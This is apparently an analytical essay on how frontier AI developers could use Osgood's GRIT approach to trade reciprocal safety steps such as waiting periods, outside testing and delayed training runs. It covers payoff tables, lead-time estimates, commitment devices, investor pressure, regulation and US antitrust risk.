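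To announce a delay in advance, a developer has to publish the planned date before moving it. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, disclosed that the company had chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Rivals could have read this five weeks before Amodei's essay, but it appeared in a list of risk factors, where few people would look for an invitation to reciprocate.

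A company can apply several of Osgood's rules almost unchanged. It can invite rivals to respond, keep to its schedule, choose steps that can be checked, and enlarge them as rivals reciprocate. It can also vary the steps so that no single research team or product bears every loss. Osgood's advice to persist when rivals don't respond needs more thought.

### Why a developer shouldn't retaliate

A developer that restores a safeguard gains some security even if other companies don't follow, whereas a country that gives up a weapon usually loses some unless its rival does the same. For example, extra weeks of testing may catch a model that would have helped somebody break into a hospital's computers. The testing also protects the developer from lawsuits and from the trouble its own agents might cause.

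This makes retaliation a bad idea. If company A shortens its tests because company B hasn't lengthened its own, the people most likely to suffer are A's customers and bystanders, while B only faces a slightly faster competitor. B can also cite A's relaxation as a reason for its own, and such responses can cascade.

If a rival doesn't respond, it is safer for a developer to keep the restored safeguard and withhold the next step. Lockwood and Thomas's players could never take a step back, so they could punish each other only by withholding further steps, and they still reached a good deal of cooperation. But the threat of withholding a step is mild. It has no effect on a rival that didn't want the next step, and it weakens as the developers run out of safeguards to restore.

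Delay is a partial exception. The first days of a delay are useful if the developer spends them testing a model and fixing its faults. After that, more days protect the public mainly if rivals wait too. A developer can therefore stop offering the extra days without putting people in much more danger, provided it said from the start that they were temporary. It should separate a *floor*, the minimum delay it keeps whatever happens, from an *extension*, which it offers for one model at a time and only in return for a reciprocal step by rivals.

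### Six possible steps

The table is for a developer that finishes a new frontier model every three months. Entries marked "est." are rough estimates, and a real developer's figures could easily be half or double these.

| Step | Competitive cost | How fast the developer can undo it | How a rival could check it | Value if unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish test results | A few days of staff time per model (est.), and rivals learn its strengths | At the next model, though it can't take back old results | Read them and repeat any public tests | Moderate: customers and officials see some of the risks |
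| Outside testing before release | 2 to 4 weeks per release (est.) | At the next release | Ask the testers | High: testers may find faults before users do |
| Misuse protections on every access route | 5 to 20% more computing (est.), and some lost customers | Within hours (est.) | Have testers try each route | High for this model, but criminals may switch to a rival's |
| Stronger weight security | Months of engineering and 2 to 6 weeks of delay (est.) | Weeks or months (est.) | Only through inspectors inside | High: it protects the developer's own property |
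| 7-day wait before a new model does AI research | 1.4 to 7 days per model (est.) | At once | Inspectors can read usage records | Moderate: it allows time to test the model first |
| Training run delayed by six weeks | 3 to 6 weeks (est.) | Within days, if the run is ready (est.) | Inspectors can see when it starts | Depends on how the developer uses the time |

Some of these estimates have a basis in current practice. The upper figure for outside testing is close to the limit in an American executive order described in Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026). Under the order, a developer can voluntarily give the government confidential access to a very capable model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The 20 per cent for misuse protections is Constantin's figure for OpenAI's new monitoring, which may not be typical. The range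 for the 7-day wait assumes that a new model makes research 20 to 100 per cent faster than the old one, which the developer can keep using while it waits.

Publishing test results is a good place to start because developers know little about one another's precautions. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI cites its own pause as an example of a safety decision made without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Developers could take the format from a law that Anthropic proposed earlier in 2026, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The law would require developers to publish a document on each high-risk model, issue a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. A company could do all of this voluntarily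 and invite its rivals to choose something from the same list.

Publishing results isn't enough alone, because outsiders often can't check them, as with OpenAI's perplexity scores. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He also points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law and a separate one of its own.

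Outside testing should therefore follow soon. Under Anthropic's proposed law, qualified third parties would test for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Major developers already allow some outside testing, but thezvi worries that the tests can't compel them to act. A new step would have to add something, such as a promise not to release the model until the testers have published their findings.

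Misuse protections and weight security don't suit a gradual exchange very well. People can reach a model through the developer's own app, its programming interface or a cloud company that resells it, and one unprotected route may be enough for a criminal. A thief also needs only one gap in security. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and is gradually replacing outside software components with its own. Such measures do little to reassure rivals, who can see hardly any of them. A developer should close these gaps for its own protection as soon as it can, without waiting for rivals to reciprocate.

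The waiting period and the delayed training run are easier to exchange because a developer can adjust them by the day. The waiting period should come first because it can begin at a week and grow, whereas a delayed training run is worth announcing only if it lasts long enough for rivals to notice. A developer could spend the first days of the wait checking that its monitoring still works, since InfoCom reports that OpenAI has found models harder to monitor as they become more capable.

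A cautious developer might publish its results and bring in outside testers in the first three months, while closing the gaps in misuse protection and security. It could then begin a short waiting period, and delay a training run only after at least one rival had reciprocated.

### Two developers over six months

Suppose developers A and B are equally capable and have no other rivals. A finishes frontier models on 1 February and 1 May, and B on 15 March and 15 June. On 5 January A announces that it will wait 7 days before using each new model for research on more capable ones. It will add a day to its second wait for every comparable day of restraint that B accepts in March. A's board also caps its unmatched waiting at 14 days until a review on 1 July.

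A's exposure is the number of days it has waited minus the comparable days it credits to B. Call B's credit in March *c*. A's exposure is 7 days in February and 7 − *c* after B's answer. In May A waits 7 + *c* days, so its exposure rises to

(7 − *c*) + (7 + *c*) = 14.

As long as the credit is accurate, B's answer doesn't affect whether A exceeds its cap, so A can promise to reward B in full and still know in January that it will stay within the cap.

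| B's answer | A waits | B's true credit | A's highest exposure | A's exposure on 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reciprocation | 7 + 14 = 21 days | 7 + 14 = 21 days | 14 days | 0 days |
| A different kind of step | 7 + 12 = 19 days | 5 + 5 = 10 days | 14 days | 9 days |
| Silence | 7 + 7 = 14 days | 0 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Cheating | 7 + 14 = 21 days | 0 days | 21 days | 21 days |

If B reciprocates fully, it waits 7 days in March and A's exposure returns to zero. A then waits 14 days in May, and B does the same in June. Each has now waited 21 days in total, so neither has lost ground to the other. To wait 21 days with its next model, A would have to raise its exposure cap, because all 21 days would be at risk until B reciprocated. A has some reason to raise it, because B has honestly reciprocated twice.

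B might instead give outside testers ten extra days with its March model before release, without saying anything about a waiting period. This delays B's sales, but B's researchers can keep using the model. A counts each extra day of testing as half a day of waiting and credits B with 5 days, so A waits 12 days in May. B repeats the step in June, which leaves A with an exposure of 9 days.

The weak point is the exchange rate, which A guessed. If the extra testing didn't slow B down at all, A's real exposure is 19 days, five over its cap. If a day of lost sales hurts as much as a day of lost research, B has given up slightly more than A. A doesn't need B to agree to the rate, but it should publish the rate before B chooses a step, or B may feel cheated by A's response.

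If B stays silent, A waits 7 days in February and another 7 in May. A has then reached its cap, so it doesn't lengthen the wait. At the review, it can keep the 7-day floor for another six months, with a new cap of 14 days. If each new model makes research 20 per cent faster, A actually loses only about 2.8 days of work in six months.

A would have trouble staying within its cap if it finished models more often. Tech Trenches gives release dates of 22 September and 9 November for Anthropic's autumn models, which are 48 days apart. A developer that finished frontier models at that pace would have nearly four in six months, and waiting 7 days for each would add up to almost 27 days. To stay within its cap without dropping the floor, it would have to start with a wait of less than four days. A should therefore choose a first step that it can keep up even when it finishes models at its fastest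 likely pace.

In the cheating case, B announces that it will match both waits. A believes it, credits it with 7 days in March and waits 14 in May. On 20 June an inspector discovers that B's researchers used both of its new models to develop more capable ones from the first day. A's exposure therefore peaked at 21 days, rather than the 14 it had assumed. A lost 7 more days than it would have if B had said nothing.

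A should publish what the inspector found and return to its 7-day floor for the next model. It shouldn't drop the floor, because the floor was never a reward for B. B could start again by letting an inspector confirm that B has waited before A gives it any credit.

A could avoid the problem by crediting only days that someone independent has confirmed. B's false promise in March would then earn no credit, and A's exposure would stay at 14 days. But an honest rival that hasn't yet let inspectors in would earn no credit either, and might give up. A might reasonably risk crediting a first answer without confirmation if it is worth only 7 days.

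Cheating may also be hard to recognise. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what counts as exempt work and what counts as capabilities work. B could sincerely claim that its researchers' work was exempt. A should ask for an explanation before it accuses B of cheating.

These sums count days of waiting, which aren't the same as days of lead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists how to measure a lead in AI capabilities among its open research questions, although it means a whole country's lead. A's cap limits how much time A gives up, but A can't use it to work out how far ahead B is. Under recursive self-improvement, each day A gives up would be worth more.

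### Promises that are hard to break

B also has to believe that A will keep its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a similar problem for states, which is how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper's methods need some adjustment for companies, which have less at stake and can make contracts that a court will enforce.

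One method is for a developer to make its promise in a way that would harm the developer if it broke it. A public announcement provides some of this pressure because reneging would damage the developer's reputation. A statement to investors provides more. Even Tech Trenches, which questions almost everything else about Anthropic's delay, accepts that the company moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A listed developer could therefore put its waiting period in its financial filings.

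A developer could also make a sacrifice that it can't recover, such as leaving chips idle for six weeks. Patell and Guest think this works badly when the eventual prize is enormous. An aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from being trusted, so it will willingly make the same sacrifice and break its promise later. They have the same doubts about sacrifices that continue whatever the state does. A company's long contract with an outside evaluator would be a sacrifice of this kind, though it is still worth having for what the evaluator finds.

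Patell and Guest prefer costs that a state can recover by behaving well. It could place money or other assets with an independent third party and lose them if it broke its promise. A developer might deposit money in January and get it back in July if inspectors confirmed both waits. However, it could then cheat the next day. Patell and Guest suggest using computer chips held in another jurisdiction. The owner could keep using them remotely for as long as it kept its promise, so the chips would never need to be returned. A developer could try something similar with a data centre that would cut off its access after a proven breach.

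It is also hard to decide how large the deposit should be, because a sum that seems large today might look trivial to a state that AI had made far richer. Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could grow over time, which a developer might arrange by setting it as a share of revenue. Patell and Guest also worry that a state could take its assets back by force, but this is less of a concern with a company, which would have to face the police.

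The strongest method is to make the forbidden act impossible. Patell and Guest consider this very hard for powerful AI, since nobody can yet guarantee how such a system will behave or prove that no secret one exists. A waiting period is much easier to enforce. A could set up its systems to block capabilities researchers from opening a new model for the first 7 days unless an embedded evaluator also approves. This wouldn't stop a developer that had hidden a second copy, but it would prevent an impatient manager from quietly ignoring the rule.

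None of these methods deals fully with a change of mind. Patell and Guest point out that a state's intentions can shift when new people take over or when great power comes within reach. A company can also replace its chief executive quickly. But Patell and Guest argue that a promise only has to last until the situation changes, so B only needs to believe that A will carry out its next wait, and perhaps the one after that.

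### Pressure from investors and staff

A's investors may object before B responds, because A is slowing itself down and can't promise them that B will follow.

Anthropic's experience is mildly reassuring. The company warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue, according to Tech Trenches. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Investors still bought a record amount of stock in November. A's cap of 14 days is about an eighth of the four-month Mythos delay.

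Investors didn't obviously punish Anthropic for the delay, but the share price on the day of Amodei's essay doesn't show much more than that. The shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading, according to The Straits Times, and closed 15.9 per cent higher, according to an Associated Press report in WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Tech Trenches points out that the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy it. The shares were also recovering from their fall the week before.

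Pressure is likely to be greatest before A's second unmatched wait, when B has already ignored the first and a director asks why A should wait again. The cap helps because the directors approved all 14 days in January, so A isn't asking them for anything new. They should also agree in advance that a fall in the share price is no reason to end a wait early, since doing so would teach B that it only has to be patient.

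Many employees would support the step. According to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief, more than 1,100 AI workers signed a letter calling on the United States to help pace the technology's development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Such employees make it harder for A to quietly abandon a published safeguard. B has such employees too, and they may ask why their own company hasn't reciprocated.

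Other employees will be frustrated, and some may quit. A researcher who has spent months on a model must now wait a week to use it while friends at B use theirs. A can reduce the frustration by having its researchers do necessary testing on the new model during the wait, and by not tying bonuses to release dates.

Recruitment may help A, as Amodei claims it has helped Anthropic. He adds that a responsible company influences its rivals most when it leads the field, but still has some influence when it doesn't. thezvi thinks candidates may praise a safety practice partly because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate the practice's importance. This would not harm A's purposes at first, but a rival that copied the practice only to attract recruits might drop it when it stopped hiring.

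### What A could announce

A's announcement in January could follow this outline.

- *Step.* A will not use a new frontier model for research on more capable models during the 7 days after it finishes training. Testing the model, repairing its faults and protecting it may continue. A publishes a list of the work it puts on each side of the line.
- *Date.* The rule starts with the model that A expects to finish on 1 February. If that date changes, A will publish the new one and explain why.
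- *Reason.* A wants to know whether a model is safe before that model helps to build its successor. It thinks the whole industry should wait longer than 7 days and is starting with a period it can afford alone.
- *Invitation.* Other frontier developers are welcome to answer with any step that restrains them to a comparable degree, such as a waiting period, extra outside testing or a later training run. A will lengthen its next wait by one day for each comparable day and publishes the rates it will use. It will keep the first 7 days even if nobody answers.
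- *Means of checking.* Embedded evaluators will compare the date on which training ended with records of who used the model and for what. They will publish their conclusion within two weeks, without needing A's approval. If a rival's claimed step turns out to be false, A will return to 7 days.
- *Review date.* On 1 July A will report how long it waited, what credit it gave and what it will do next.

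A might not publish its 14-day cap. Osgood's initiator had good reason to hide its limit, because a rival that knew the limit could wait until the initiator gave up. A has less reason to hide its cap, since it can tolerate repeating the 7-day wait and B has no end date to wait for. But if A published the cap, people would ask what happens on the fifteenth day, and A wouldn't have an answer until the review.

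## What happens if some rivals never respond?

Osgood designed GRIT for two superpowers, and A and B each had only one rival. But the United States has at least five frontier AI developers, and several Chinese companies are not far behind them. An initiator could restore a safeguard and see one rival reciprocate while the rest don't respond.

### One invitation, several rivals

If the Soviet Union ignored a conciliatory step by the United States, everyone knew who had failed to respond. Four companies can more easily ignore an invitation to reciprocate, because each can wait for another to go first and none has to explain why it didn't respond.

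A rival that never responds also gains from the others' restraint. Suppose a developer gives up 2 points to restore a safeguard that reduces a shared danger. The reduction is worth 1 point to each of five developers, including the one that restored the safeguard.

| Developers that restore the safeguard | Score of each that restores it | Score of each that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
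| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | – |

A developer always scores 1 point more by staying out, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with five players.

Three developers can gain by acting together, even if the other two never join. A group of exactly three may also be more stable than a larger one. If one of the three leaves, the other two no longer gain and will probably stop, so the one that left soon gains nothing either. If one member of a group of four leaves, the remaining three still gain and have reason to continue, so the one that left keeps scoring 3 instead of 2. With payoffs like these, an initiator should expect one or two rivals never to respond, and shouldn't take their silence to mean that the whole attempt has failed.

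Having several rivals also makes it harder for A to reciprocate selectively. A can withhold its next step from a single rival that doesn't respond, but with four rivals, withholding it also penalises those that did. A could give the rivals that responded something extra, such as early warnings about security flaws in its own systems, although keeping safety information from a careless company has obvious drawbacks.

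### Safeguards that one laggard can undo

Some safeguards help roughly in proportion to the share of developers that adopt them. Suppose each of five developers has a 5 per cent chance a year of a serious accident with its AI agents, and better testing cuts this to 1 per cent. The yearly chance of at least one accident is 23 per cent if none of them improves its testing, 9 per cent if four do, and 5 per cent if all five do. Adoption by four of the five therefore achieves almost four-fifths of the benefit.

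Protections against misuse work differently because a criminal can choose which model to use. If four developers' models refuse to help with an attack but a fifth's equally capable model will, the four refusals prevent very little. Open-weight models make this problem worse, since anyone can download the weights and strip out the protections. A cap on model capability also fails if one developer ignores it. These safeguards resemble the weakest-link game, in which players in large groups soon chose the lowest effort.

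Suppose each of four rivals has a 70 per cent chance of responding, whatever the others do. There is then a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one responds, but only a 24 per cent chance that all four do. The second figure is probably too low, because one response makes the next more likely. Even so, an initiator would be wise to start with safeguards that work even if some rivals don't take part.

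The leading developers' safeguards still help if the developer that never responds is behind them, and how much they help depends on the size of the gap. If its model is four months behind, the safeguards give hospitals and banks four extra months to fix the flaws that such a model could find.

### How many weeks could the leaders give up?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Separately, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The two comparisons overlap, since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei estimates that American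 companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the gap could widen to nine months as Chinese developers struggle with export controls and a crackdown on copying.

If a group of leading developers stopped improving its models while everyone else continued, the nearest developer outside the group would eventually catch up. The table shows how long that would take.

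| Who stops | Nearest outsider | Lead | If the group stops completely | If it works at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Another American developer | 3 months | 13 weeks | 26 weeks |
| All five frontier developers | Open-weight models | 4 months | 17 weeks | 35 weeks |
| All five | Chinese models, average gap | 7 months | 30 weeks | 61 weeks |
| All five | Chinese models, if the gap widens | 9 months | 39 weeks | 78 weeks |

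The three-month figure in the top row is a guess based on Amodei's remark that American companies are rarely more than "a few months" apart, and it may be too high. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model that ranked third in the world in July, had dropped to ninth by mid-September after Meta, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI released models that overtook it.

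The calculation makes four assumptions:

- The outsider improves as fast as the leaders did when they were at its level. If it is only half as fast, because it gets less help from AI in its research, it takes twice as long to catch a group that has stopped completely, and it never catches one that works at half speed. If it is a quarter faster, it catches a stopped group in 14 weeks instead of 17.
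- Released models show the true gap. Leaders that keep their best models to themselves have more time than the table suggests.
- The leaders make no progress while they wait. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during its delay, so this is too harsh.
- The outsider doesn't depend on the leaders. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting abilities from American models, a technique called distillation. China's Commerce Ministry called this groundless. If the agencies are right, a pause in American releases would eventually slow the Chinese developers too.

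The 17-week figure is cautious for another reason. Epoch AI's four months is the average time open-weight models take to match a closed model's earlier score. But closed models improve in jumps, so by then the best of them is usually well ahead. The average gap is 8 points on the index, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier rises by 14 points a year. At that rate, outsiders would need about 30 weeks to catch up if the leaders stopped improving.

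Other measures make the lead look smaller. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese model was 3 per cent behind on the LiveBench tests, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. A percentage gap can't be converted into weeks, though, and scores tend to bunch together as models approach the maximum.

Small steps use up very little of the lead. If new models make research 20 per cent faster and each developer finishes four a year, waiting 14 days before using each one sets a developer back about 11 days a year. At that rate, a 17-week lead would last more than ten years. If new models double the speed of research, the same wait sets a developer back 56 days a year, and the lead lasts about two years. A single six-week delay by all five developers would use up about a third of the lead.

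No sensible group would use up its whole lead. If the five developers wanted to stay two months ahead of open-weight models, they could give up about nine weeks. But politicians would have to choose that margin, and they seem reluctant to. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that "get ahead first" can then become a permanent excuse for not slowing down, since an anxious country will never think its lead is big enough. An initiator could avoid this by publishing its margin before it starts.

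### What models of the race predict

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers who race in pairs towards a large prize. Working safely costs money. Working unsafely is *s* times as fast but carries some risk of a disaster that wipes out everything the developer has earned. Developers copy whichever approach earns more.

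In a short race where unsafe work is *s* times as fast as safe work, developers end up working safely without intervention if the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If the risk is below 1 − 1/*s*, they do better as a group by working unsafely. Between these values, they would all be better off working safely, but most end up working unsafely. If *s* is 1.5, this happens when the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent.

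Han and colleagues then let developers promise each other to work safely. The promise takes effect only if both make it. If one breaks it, the other developer or an outside institution slows the offender down, while developers that never promised go unpunished. In the middle range, this produced more safety than punishment without promises, and it avoided punishing developers for taking risks that were worthwhile in the model.

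In the main version of the model, developers who are willing to promise to work safely will work unsafely if their partner refuses to promise, which is how a cascade starts. But when the researchers had these developers work safely anyway, overall safety was similar. This gives some support for keeping a restored safeguard when a rival doesn't respond. The model's main weakness is that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. If bystanders can be hurt too, fewer of the risks are worth taking.

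Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated nearly the same race on networks in which developers compete only with those they are connected to. Little changed when all developers had about the same number of connections, but when a few had far more than the rest, unsafe work became much less common under almost all conditions. They suggest that a government could influence a whole industry by focusing on the well-connected minority.

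That would be good news for an initiator with many connections, but the simulations involved at least 100 developers, each of which either always worked safely or never did. When only five companies all compete with one another, none has more connections than the rest. The finding may apply better to the wider industry, where many smaller firms build products on a few companies' models.

In a working paper summarised by UChicago Harris (2026), Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn assume that a catastrophe hurts everyone, including companies that stayed out of the race. In their model, each company divides its resources between speed and safety, and believes that being first is enormously valuable. As more companies enter, each spends a larger share on speed, which makes the race more dangerous. When there are only a few companies, giving them more resources can make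 the race safer, because they have enough for both speed and safety.

Their model also predicts that if one company makes a convincing commitment to slow down, its rivals will slow down too, presumably because they don't need to go as fast to keep up. This is the most encouraging theoretical result for GRIT with several rivals, because it requires no agreement. But it depends on the rivals taking the danger seriously. A company that thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely would see a slower leader mainly as a chance to overtake.

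### Washington and Beijing

Governments could require the silent companies to respond, but neither Washington nor Beijing welcomed Amodei's call for a slower pace. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's first essay, President Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force.

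The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026) describes the Chinese reaction. Also on 13 September, the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The next day a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said all parties should work together. Chinese officials also worry about AI, and the head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system for managing its security risks.

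Amodei had given Beijing a reason to be suspicious by asking, in the same essay, for both China's cooperation and continued limits on its access to advanced chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wondered what cooperation on those terms would look like. Osgood would have expected this reaction, since he thought threats destroy the credibility of promises. In Amodei's defence, the chip restrictions help preserve the lead that allows American developers to slow down, much as Osgood's minimum deterrent allowed a country to take risks.

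The American and Chinese governments have since moved a little closer. On 25 September, after the Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited Washington, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other, which Amodei applauded. The channel doesn't slow anyone down, but Osgood would have considered it a reasonable first step. On 29 September Trump and six American companies signed the voluntary White House accord. Trump still cites the Chinese threat as one of his arguments for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

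### After a long silence

An initiator that has waited a year for an answer could keep its restored safeguard at the original level. It would give up little by doing so, as the figures for the 14-day wait show, and a rival could still reciprocate later, perhaps after an accident or a change of leadership. The objection is that silent rivals benefit without doing anything in return, so they have no reason to change. Keeping the safeguard would also set the initiator back further if AI speeds up research, which is when falling behind would harm it most.

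It could instead form a smaller group with the rivals that did answer. The blogger Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch them. If so, those two companies could slow the frontier considerably. With the scores in the five-developer example, two would only break even, so they would want a third. Google DeepMind is the obvious candidate because its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, supported Amodei's September proposal.

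The group would have only about 13 weeks before another American developer caught up, and it would face questions about its motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be permitted to police itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down. Rules written by the leading developers may well favor them. An outside body could write the rules instead, but the group would lose some of the speed and flexibility that make voluntary action attractive.

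Customers, insurers and staff can put pressure on just the company that hasn't responded, which the initiator can't do by withholding its own steps. A hospital could refuse to buy any model that outsiders haven't tested. An insurer could charge a business more for using an untested model, as long as companies remain liable for the harm their models cause. Amodei's experience with recruits suggests that developers notice this kind of pressure.

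Pressure from customers and insurers is weakest where the danger is greatest. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has no contract that would let a customer or an insurer make demands. Insurers also have little past data for pricing a catastrophe, and the damage could exceed everything the insurer and the developer own. thezvi calls liability a vital tool but says it isn't enough on its own, because the incentives aren't aligned.

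The remaining option is law, which Amodei now favours. UA.News quotes him as saying that "the only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law", and InfoCom reports his argument that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. That argument clearly holds for misuse protections, but much less so for testing for accidents. Under his proposal, the government could block a company from training or deploying a model whose abilities had outgrown its safeguards. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors offer a reason to believe such requests are sincere. A company that wants to be careful may support rules because they free it from having to match careless rivals, even if it isn't unusually public-spirited.

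Congress may take a long time. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote on 1 December that Amodei's proposals had received little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. Some opponents want more regulation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning AI too powerful for people to control. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the Democrats take over both houses in January. That may help, but Trump can still veto a bill. Congress and the states also disagree about whether a federal law should stop states from passing stricter ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that the states have led AI regulation so far.

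Han and colleagues would add that a rule for everyone can do harm if regulators misjudge the risk, because it also stops worthwhile experiments. An initiator can help by publishing what its own safeguard cost and which faults it caught, so that lawmakers don't have to guess.

An American law would bind all five frontier developers, raising the time available from about 13 weeks to at least 17, but it wouldn't bind a company in Beijing. If each developer produces four new models a year and new models make research 20 per cent faster, Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would set each developer back 48 to 72 days a year. A 17-week lead would then last around two years, or four to six months if new models doubled the speed of research. Lawmakers would therefore need to let a regulator adjust the wait as the gap changes, or persuade China to adopt one too.

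## Does competition law allow a developer to invite rivals to match it?

Until Congress passes a law, a developer that follows Osgood has to ask its rivals directly to hold back too. Competition law exists largely to prevent such arrangements between companies. A developer is free to restore a safeguard by itself, but inviting rivals to do the same carries more legal risk, especially if the developer offers something in return.

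### Acting alone

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Each of these needs at least two parties. If a developer decides to test its models for four extra weeks whatever its rivals do, it has agreed nothing with anybody, so section 1 doesn't apply. (Section 2 covers companies acting alone, but only if they monopolise a market or try to.)

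Even people suing the developers don't object to a company slowing down by itself. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports on a proposed class action that four subscribers to AI services filed on 18 September. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable.

If developers do agree, a court first has to decide which of two tests to apply. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, explains that some agreements, including price fixing and "naked" restrictions on output (those with no purpose except to reduce competition), are illegal whatever their effects. Courts judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A pacing agreement could fall into the first group, where a safety justification would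 probably not make it legal.

Companies can also form an agreement without signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the Supreme Court held that film distributors had conspired when each received the same proposal, knew that the others had too, and went along with it. Similar behaviour alone doesn't prove an agreement, since rivals often respond to the same events in the same way. But if rivals match a developer, what it said beforehand may become evidence of one.

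The subscribers rely on public statements of this kind to argue that the companies coordinated. They point mainly to 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay within hours. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The case looks weak so far, because Altman's firmest promise was to admit evaluators, which doesn't reduce anybody's output, and the support for pacing came without dates or amounts. It would be stronger if one developer had offered to wait 14 days and another had then done so. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) still described the lawsuit as new on 8 November, and no court appears to have ruled on its merits.

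### Invitations that nobody accepted

A developer that invites rivals to match it can face legal action even if they all ignore the invitation. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair methods of competition, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used it against "invitations to collude". *Statement of Chairman Leibowitz, Commissioner Kovacic, and Commissioner Rosch* (2010) explains that the FTC doesn't have to prove an agreement or any harm to competition in such a case.

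The FTC's *Valassis Communications, Inc.; Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order* (2006) describes an invitation made in public. Valassis printed coupon booklets for Sunday newspapers and was in a price war with its only American rival, News America. In July 2004 its chief executive opened a conference call with analysts, knowing that News America would be listening. He said Valassis would stop trying to win back its lost market share and would quote News America's customers at least $6 a page, well above the market price. Valassis would then look for "concrete evidence" of reciprocity in "short order", and would resume the price war if it saw none.

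U-Haul, which rents out trucks, did something similar in February 2008. According to the FTC's *U-Haul International, Inc. and AMERCO; Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order* (2010), U-Haul's chairman told analysts that the company had raised its rates and that competitors should do the same. He said U-Haul would wait a while longer for its rival Budget to follow before lowering them again, and would accept a difference of 3 to 5 per cent between their rates. U-Haul managers had also telephoned Budget privately.

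Either speech would make a fairly good GRIT announcement if its prices were replaced with days of delay. Both companies said what they would do and invited a response, and U-Haul also showed some patience and left its rival some choice about the form of that response. The FTC gave three reasons for acting against such invitations when it can't prove that anyone accepted: it is hard to know whether a rival has accepted, the invitation serves no legitimate business purpose, and even an unaccepted invitation can help rivals coordinate by revealing the sender's intentions. Osgood wanted initiatives to reveal intentions for much the same reason.

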